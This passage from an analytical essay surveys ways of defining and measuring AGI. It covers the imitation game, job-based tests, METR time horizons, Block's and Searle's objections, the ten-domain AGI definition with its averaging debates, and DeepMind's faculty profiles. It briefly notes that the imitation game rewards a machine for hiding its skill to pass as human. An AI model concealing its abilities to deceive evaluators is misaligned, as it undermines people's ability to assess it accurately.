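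*ARC-AGI-3* partly answers Pfister and Jud by replacing the grids with interactive games in which the agent isn't given the goal. The agent has to explore, and it can't check a complete answer against worked examples first. These games still cover only a small part of what people can learn. Anyone claiming that a machine can learn nursing or carpentry as efficiently as a person would have to test it on those skills alongside people who are also starting from scratch.

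## Intelligence as skill at the tasks people do

The skill account judges intelligence by results alone. Similarly, a hospital choosing software to read X-rays wants to know how many fractures it misses. It makes no difference to the patients whether the software learned from a thousand images or a million.

The main advantage of this definition is that people can observe what a system does. They can give a machine and a person the same work and compare the results, without first estimating how much each already knew. Results are also what most people outside the field care about. An employer needs to know whether a system can do a job, and a regulator needs to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can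 do most or all knowledge work.

The account also doesn't depend on a theory of what a mind is. In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and that the second question is much easier to answer.

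*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that definitions like these give engineers no idea what to build. That is true, but a definition doesn't have to include instructions for building the thing it defines, just as we can define a fast car by its speed without explaining how engines work.

### From conversation to employment

Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so the game covers a wide range of knowledge in a single format.

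The game also rewards deception. A machine that multiplied two twelve-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it wasn't human, so it has to hide some of its skill. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the game, simulating human typing errors may have helped more than intelligence did. Morris and colleagues note that language models already pass some versions of the game and conclude that passing isn't enough to show general intelligence.

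In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested testing machines on jobs instead of conversation. His employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The result depends on how one counts jobs. If machines can do 500 of 1,000 occupations, but those 500 employ only a tenth of all workers, the score is 50% by occupation and 10% by worker. Nilsson hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each. His test still appears among the proposals in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

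OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test, which requires only acceptable performance. Morris and colleagues like economic value as a measure but see two problems. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, although they can count indirectly if they help someone run a company. A system also creates economic value only when people use it, so a machine that could do a job might not qualify if the law forbids its use. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They also suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021.

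Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test, in which an AI gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues approve of using a long, complex task but worry about the risks of a system that aims only at profit. An AI could also pass this test through a single lucky investment.

Ng's version, the Turing-AGI Test, keeps Turing's judge but doesn't require the machine to pass as human. The machine and a skilled professional each get a computer with a web browser and video-calling software. The judge designs several days of work that neither has seen before, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it works as well as the professional. Because the work includes training, it tests some learning as well as existing skill. Success at one job would be little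 evidence of generality, so a convincing result would require many judges who design different kinds of work.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge capabilities and not processes, so a system doesn't have to think like a person, be conscious or have feelings to count as an AGI. They also prefer realistic tasks that people value to tasks that are merely easy to grade, and they replace the single finishing line with a series of levels:

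| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

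The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults. To reach a level as a general system, it has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. They match OpenAI's definition to the Virtuoso level and several older definitions to Competent. Some disputes about whether a system is an AGI may therefore be about which level should count as AGI.

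They don't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people don't perform consistently at everything either. Suppose one system is at the 55th percentile on 80 of 100 tasks and at the 5th on the rest, while another is at the 48th on all 100. If Competent AGI requires 75 tasks, only the first system qualifies. If it requires 90, neither does.

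Their table has only two values for generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels for generality too, including one for agents that can operate across most human cognitive domains.

Morris and colleagues require that a general system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help, because developers can't prepare it for every possible use. But they treat learning as one more skill to test and don't lower a system's score for what it already knew. Chollet's objection that developers can raise skill by adding training data still applies to all the other tasks.

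### Measuring skill by the length of tasks

*Levels of AGI* did not include a test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring skill by the length of the tasks a system can complete. A system's "50% time horizon" is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

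*METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and then fits a curve of this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2.

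The horizon depends heavily on how reliable the system has to be. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 2/3. If the curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and even a few faulty tasks could distort it. Still, the 12-hour figure is of little use to a company that can tolerate only one mistake in a hundred.

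A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

Kwa et al. (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

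*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

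The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

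Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks are for machines using results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

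### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most jobs have neither, and AI models do worse without them. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design tests of AI systems for its own researchers to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

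*OpenAI's Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the work of OpenAI's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a finished model). If agents succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks of this kind and on week-long METR tasks, counting a working week, the task lengths differ more than tenfold.

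*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. According to Faisal's summary, it puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Some tasks that staff give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, but it is still too large to ignore. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found no model that met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

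This evidence shows that skill at tasks a computer can grade is a poor estimate of skill at other tasks, so testers who want to measure performance on real work have to pay people to judge it. It doesn't count against defining intelligence by skill.

### Block's machine

In a 1981 paper, Ned Block objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing and store them in a lookup machine. When the judge sends a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass the imitation game, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

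The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely too few. A conversation of 30 turns can then go in

1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Ng's test would require an even larger table, since it lasts several days and involves more than text.

Block answered that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was asking what the word "intelligence" means. His objection is fair when applied to a definition, because if we wouldn't call the machine intelligent, intelligence can't simply be the ability to give the right replies. It is weaker when applied to using skill as evidence, because anyone who meets a machine that talks sensibly for an hour can be sure it isn't using Block's table.

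But they can be sure only because the real machine is small. It has to produce a vast number of suitable replies from far less stored information, so it needs some general way of working them out. Defenders who dismiss the table because of its size therefore concede that efficiency matters and that the replies alone don't show intelligence.

The concession is smaller than it may look, because it concerns how much a system stores, while Chollet's measure concerns how much knowledge and practice the system needed. A compact program might have learned from trillions of words, or its programmers might have written every rule by hand. Someone who wants to avoid the concession can say, as Legg and Hutter do, that a big enough table would be intelligent.

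Small versions of Block's machine do exist. A model that has memorised the answers to a published exam looks them up and can get full marks without being able to answer a new question. This is a good reason for Ng's secret tasks and for Morris and colleagues' proposal that testers keep adding new tasks.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's objection is about understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook, copies out the characters it specifies and passes back the result. The answers are good enough to convince the people outside that a fluent speaker is writing them.

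Searle argued that he would understand no Chinese, even though he would be doing exactly what a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. His target was "strong AI", his term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His critics could say that a second mind, which does understand, would be running inside his head. Both the second mind and memorising a rulebook that would fill a library sound strange, and our intuitions about such a case may be unreliable. Other critics suggested connecting the program to cameras and a robot body,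 so that its symbols referred to things it could see. Searle thought this would only give him more symbols to manipulate.

Whoever is right, Searle's argument doesn't refute the skill account, because he assumes that the room answers perfectly. He denies that skill amounts to understanding, and Morris and colleagues never say that it does. But the skill account departs somewhat from ordinary usage, since many people wouldn't call something intelligent if they were convinced that it understood nothing.

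An employer could still worry that a system without understanding will fail when something unexpected happens. Testers can check this by giving it unexpected problems. If it handles them as well as a person does, its lack of understanding makes no difference to the work, though it may matter a great deal to how we should treat the system.

### When machines succeed

Many people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine had won, an example of what researchers call the AI effect. Critics of the skill account can argue that if every task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a program masters it, perhaps no task was ever what we meant by intelligence, and a longer list of tasks won't help. Defenders usually reply that the critics are changing the standard after machines have met it.

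The change of mind about chess was reasonable. People who play chess well can do many other things, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well and do nothing else. That is a reason to doubt any single task as a test, but not a large and varied collection of tasks. GPT-6 Astra is much harder to dismiss as another Deep Blue. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, along with a less impressive 41.4% on AutomationBench.

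Morris and colleagues' levels offer a sensible way to handle such cases. They classify Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow system, which gives it full credit for its chess but none for generality. Aguilera Briones thinks it is harder to move the goalposts with several levels than with a single yes-or-no threshold. But he adds that people could still do so, because there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

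### Which tasks count as "most work"

Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including following a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but passing all five may not be enough to show that it is one.

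Testers can sample the list of tasks, as pollsters sample voters. A random sample of 400 tasks would usually show within five percentage points what share of all tasks a system can do. But a random sample is hard to get, because testers need some catalogue of work to draw from and tend to choose tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to grade. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use and found growth similar to that in software, though its data for many of these areas were less reliable. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

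The catalogue of tasks also changes, partly because of the machines. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each worth 1 unit, and machines become better than people at 60 of them. Competition cuts the price of those 60 by 90%, and people buy no more of them than before. Those tasks are now worth 6 units and the rest are worth 40, so the machines' share of the total value is 13%. Although their abilities have not declined, the machines have gone from outperforming people at most economically valuable work to outperforming them at a small part of it.

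A tester can avoid this by fixing the date of the list, for instance by using all the work that people did for pay in 2018. Scores from different years are then comparable, but over time more of the listed work stops mattering, and the list leaves out whatever replaced it. Statisticians who track prices have the same problem with their basket of goods, so they update it from time to time. Updating the list could change whether a system qualifies as AGI, so testers should report its score on both the old list and the new one.

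### How much help the model gets

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. AGI Society reports that the score rose to 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between requests. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. This gives a fairer picture of what the model can do, but ordinary customers may not get the same results. Similarly, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write good prompts.

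A system can rely on other software and still count as generally intelligent. People use tools too, and accountants are usually tested with a spreadsheet. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tools to suit the task, and would compare a self-driving car with a human driver who has modern safety aids. A tester can treat the model and its harness as one system if the same harness is used for every task. If engineers have to build a new harness for each task, some of the generality comes from their work.

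Help from people during the task is harder to account for. If a manager divides a project into twenty steps, checks each result and sends back the bad ones, the finished work reflects the manager's skill as well as the machine's. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" rules out extreme cases of this but leaves open how much supervision is too much. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Even an agent that works alone may have had help beforehand. Someone wrote the instructions for each of METR's tasks and decided what would count as success, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

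## Intelligence as breadth and evenness of abilities

On the skill account, a system can make up for failing at some work by being very good at the rest, but on the breadth account it can do so only partly, if at all. "General" means having many kinds of ability, and a system that lacks one of them will fail at every task that needs it. For example, an office assistant might write excellent letters but remember nothing from one day to the next. It couldn't learn how a client likes to be treated or notice that the same invoice had arrived three times that month, and writing even better letters wouldn't help.

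A list of abilities is also much shorter than a list of jobs. Thousands of occupations draw on the same few abilities, such as memory and planning. Testers who measure these abilities might be able to predict how well a system will do jobs that don't exist yet.

### The ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human abilities with a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists built the model over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

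Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that gets all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
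| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
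| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own points. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding rules from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for judging what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 of the points for finding rules and the point for adapting to feedback.

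The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available and rephrase questions to check whether a developer has trained a model on the originals. This makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could give the same system different scores. Their definition leaves out physical skills and the specialist knowledge of particular jobs, so they don't offer the score as a forecast of automation.

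The totals are now mainly of historical interest. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website.

### How the averaging rule decides the score

Adding up ten equally weighted domains amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. Suppose one system scores 80% in five domains and 20% in the other five, while another scores 50% in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, separates them:

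Uneven system: (80⁵ × 20⁵)^(1/10) = √(80 × 20) = 40

Even system: (50¹⁰)^(1/10) = 50

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has a geometric mean of 0 and an arithmetic mean of 90.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because it lets strengths compensate for severe weaknesses. Fourati uses a formula that covers a whole family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

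M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still and gives the uneven system 32. Fourati's proposed "coherence" measure averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1, which gives the uneven system about 40.

Fourati applied these averages to the scores in the earlier version of the definition:

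| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the geometric mean of its scores should be zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on that number. A replacement of 0.01% gives a geometric mean of about 24%, while 1% gives about 39%.

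The coherence measure has the same weakness. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its coherence would have been about 36% instead of 24%. No test of memory is precise enough to justify such a jump. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30% on memory and is otherwise identical. Its coherence would be roughly 55%, and more than a third of the improvement would come from the first percentage point on memory.

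Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a benchmark with easier puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

Strict averages also give odd results for people. A deaf adult could be outstanding in every domain except hearing and still have a geometric mean of zero, yet deaf people don't lack general intelligence. Dividing the domains more finely makes the problem worse, since almost everyone would score zero on some narrow ability. When Fourati took geometric means within domains, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without the weights, because of the one point it lost for adapting to feedback.

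Under the original definition, a system must score 100% in all ten domains to count as AGI, whichever of these averages is used, because no domain score can exceed 100%. The choice of average does affect how far a system appears to be from AGI, and it would affect which systems qualify under a lower threshold, such as 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

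### Weights and the "checklist" objection

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticizes the definition for treating intelligence as a "flat checklist". The definition weights all ten abilities equally, even though some depend on others. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but even a fast one can't build on its experience if it can't store anything new.

Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more closely tied to general intelligence in people or that other abilities depend on. One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to storing and retrieving long-term memories, and 6% to speed. These weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. Storing long-term memories, the gap that worries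 Reynolds most, would count for less than before.

Other weights would lower the score, but no reasonable set of weights would make a missing ability disqualifying, because a zero in one domain lowers a weighted sum by at most that domain's weight. Anyone who thinks a system without lasting memory can't be generally intelligent should set a minimum score for memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the criticism that their weights are arbitrary. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds suggests reporting the total under both equal and unequal weights to see whether the choice makes much difference.

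Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a new session without the earlier text. Reynolds thinks of general intelligence as a group of abilities plus whatever holds them together under stress, much as a species is a group of traits that reproduction and shared ancestry hold together. On this view, a test should check whether the abilities last.

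To test lasting learning, Reynolds would teach a system new facts and procedures, test it immediately, and test it again after one, three and seven days without notes or tools. The measure is the average of

later score / first score

with each ratio capped at 1. If a system gets 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, the ratios are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so it has kept half of what it learned. Two further measures record whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in conditions, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

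The original definition already includes some of this, because its memory tasks include questions about yesterday's conversations or a film from last weekend. But it doesn't require testers to repeat the reasoning or mathematics tasks on another day. Adding that requirement would improve the definition with little extra work.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind that included Shane Legg proposed a different list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

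- Perception, and the generation of outputs such as speech, text and movement
- Attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- Metacognition, which is knowing about one's own thinking and being able to monitor it
- Executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching to another approach
- Problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others at once

Burnell and colleagues don't count mathematics, reading or speed as separate faculties. They would measure speed on its own because it depends partly on hardware. Learning, the main concern of the learning-speed account, is one of their ten faculties.

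The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

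The result is a profile, not a single score. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

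They published only imaginary profiles because good tests for several faculties didn't exist yet. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Until then, it is only a reasonable guess that ten faculties can predict performance in thousands of jobs.

### What the competition produced

To get more tests, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, held a public competition with $200,000 in prizes. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

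zxsimon's blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, one of the winning entries in the executive functions track. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources by hand each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but kept building.

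Another set of games involves battles between creatures whose strengths against one another are hidden. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about turn 13. The game then reversed the creatures' strengths, and the model didn't explore again. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

Five testers are far from the representative sample Burnell and colleagues asked for. Turn Bench's co-creator also doubts that a high score would predict success at real work, and notes that a model's score depends on the prompt's wording. The failures are still informative, because the games require very little knowledge and the right strategy is simple.

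*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items each, three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58. Without human scores on the same items, it would be hard to tell whether 0.58 is poor.

The judging also drew criticism. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that AI had obviously written a different winning entry. A badly written entry could still contain a good test, but someone would have to check it carefully, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for independent verification.

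### Whose memory is it?

A strong ability can mask a weak one. Language models without lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time they start, and models that make up facts can search for the correct ones online. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database doesn't replace learning from experience.

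When GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the standard harness let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize. Someone who counts only what the model itself retains would give it no credit for those notes.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. They admit that this makes intelligence depend on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

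Reynolds suggests removing the support in stages. In an invented example, two systems recall 80% of some material with full support. When testers weaken the support and then remove it, the first system's recall falls to 45% and then 20%, while the second's falls only to 70% and then 65%. Reynolds regards the support as a real extension of ability only for the second system.

Testing a model without its notes is a good way to find out what it can do alone, but it seems too strict as a general rule. A doctor who consults patient records would also do badly without them, and nobody considers the doctor less competent for that. If the notes are always available and the system uses them well, an employer has little reason to care where the memory is stored. Testers can report results with and without notes, and they should give people in the comparison group a notebook if the machine has one.

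### Reliable success up to a level of difficulty

Evenness can also mean solving easy tasks reliably before solving hard ones occasionally. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues based a measure on this idea in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). No agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so they count an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

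Let f(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. The measure has three steps:

capability = ∫ f(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h × f(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread measures how gradually success falls as tasks get harder, and it is zero for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

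Suppose two agents, one steady and one erratic, face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. The erratic agent solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 5.

Steady: spread = √(2 × 13 − 25) = 1, so generality = 1

Erratic: spread = √(2 × 25 − 25) = 5, so generality = 0.2

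The erratic agent solves some problems that the steady one can't, but users can't rely on it for even the simplest request. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that individuals can be highly capable without being very general, and vice versa.

Most AI benchmarks concentrate on difficult tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a 544-prompt test of easy ones, which Kelly (2026) describes in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the test is meant to show whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A model that fell short on these questions would be less general, even if it also solved research problems.

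The 2021 measure depends on whose performance sets the difficulty scale. People and computers find different things hard, as Moravec's paradox shows, so each will tend to look erratic on a scale based on the other's performance. The measure also doesn't ensure that a test includes varied tasks. A chess program that solves every chess problem up to a certain difficulty and none above it would score as perfectly general on a test made up only of chess problems, so testers still need a list of different kinds of task.

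### Using human abilities as the standard

A list of abilities based on people may include some that machines don't need. Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, for example by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, but a program that sends commands directly to other software doesn't need a mouse.

Burnell and colleagues expect some human abilities to be irrelevant for machines, and machines to have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They plan to revise their list of abilities as researchers learn more. They judge a system by what it achieves, not how it does so. For example, a language model processes text without seeing letters, so they require only that it understand a passage at least as well as a human reader.

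This prevents testers from penalising a machine for working differently from a human. But a list of human abilities, like Chollet's human scope, would still be a poor way to judge the alien Wang describes.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. This seems to undermine the use of an educated adult as the standard, because if people are specialists, matching one wouldn't make a machine general. But an educated adult can serve as a reference point, as sea level does for measuring mountains, without being able to solve every possible problem. This answers the objection, although "general" then means "about as broad as a person". Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their standard is not the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people.

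Most educated adults would probably fail to meet either standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. DeepMind's milestone requires beating the median in all ten faculties, which only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would do if the faculties were unrelated. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share must be larger, but it is surely well below half. Giving the full set of tests to a few thousand adults would show how many reach each standard and give "human-level" a clear meaning.

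## Does speed of learning differ from skill? Evidence from unfamiliar games

Wang's argument shows that equally skilled systems can learn at different speeds, but not how often they do. If every system that did well on ordinary tests also learned unfamiliar things quickly, testers would not need to measure learning speed separately. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that Chollet and ARC Prize designed around his idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills.

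### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, a test Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private set scored 97% and 98%.

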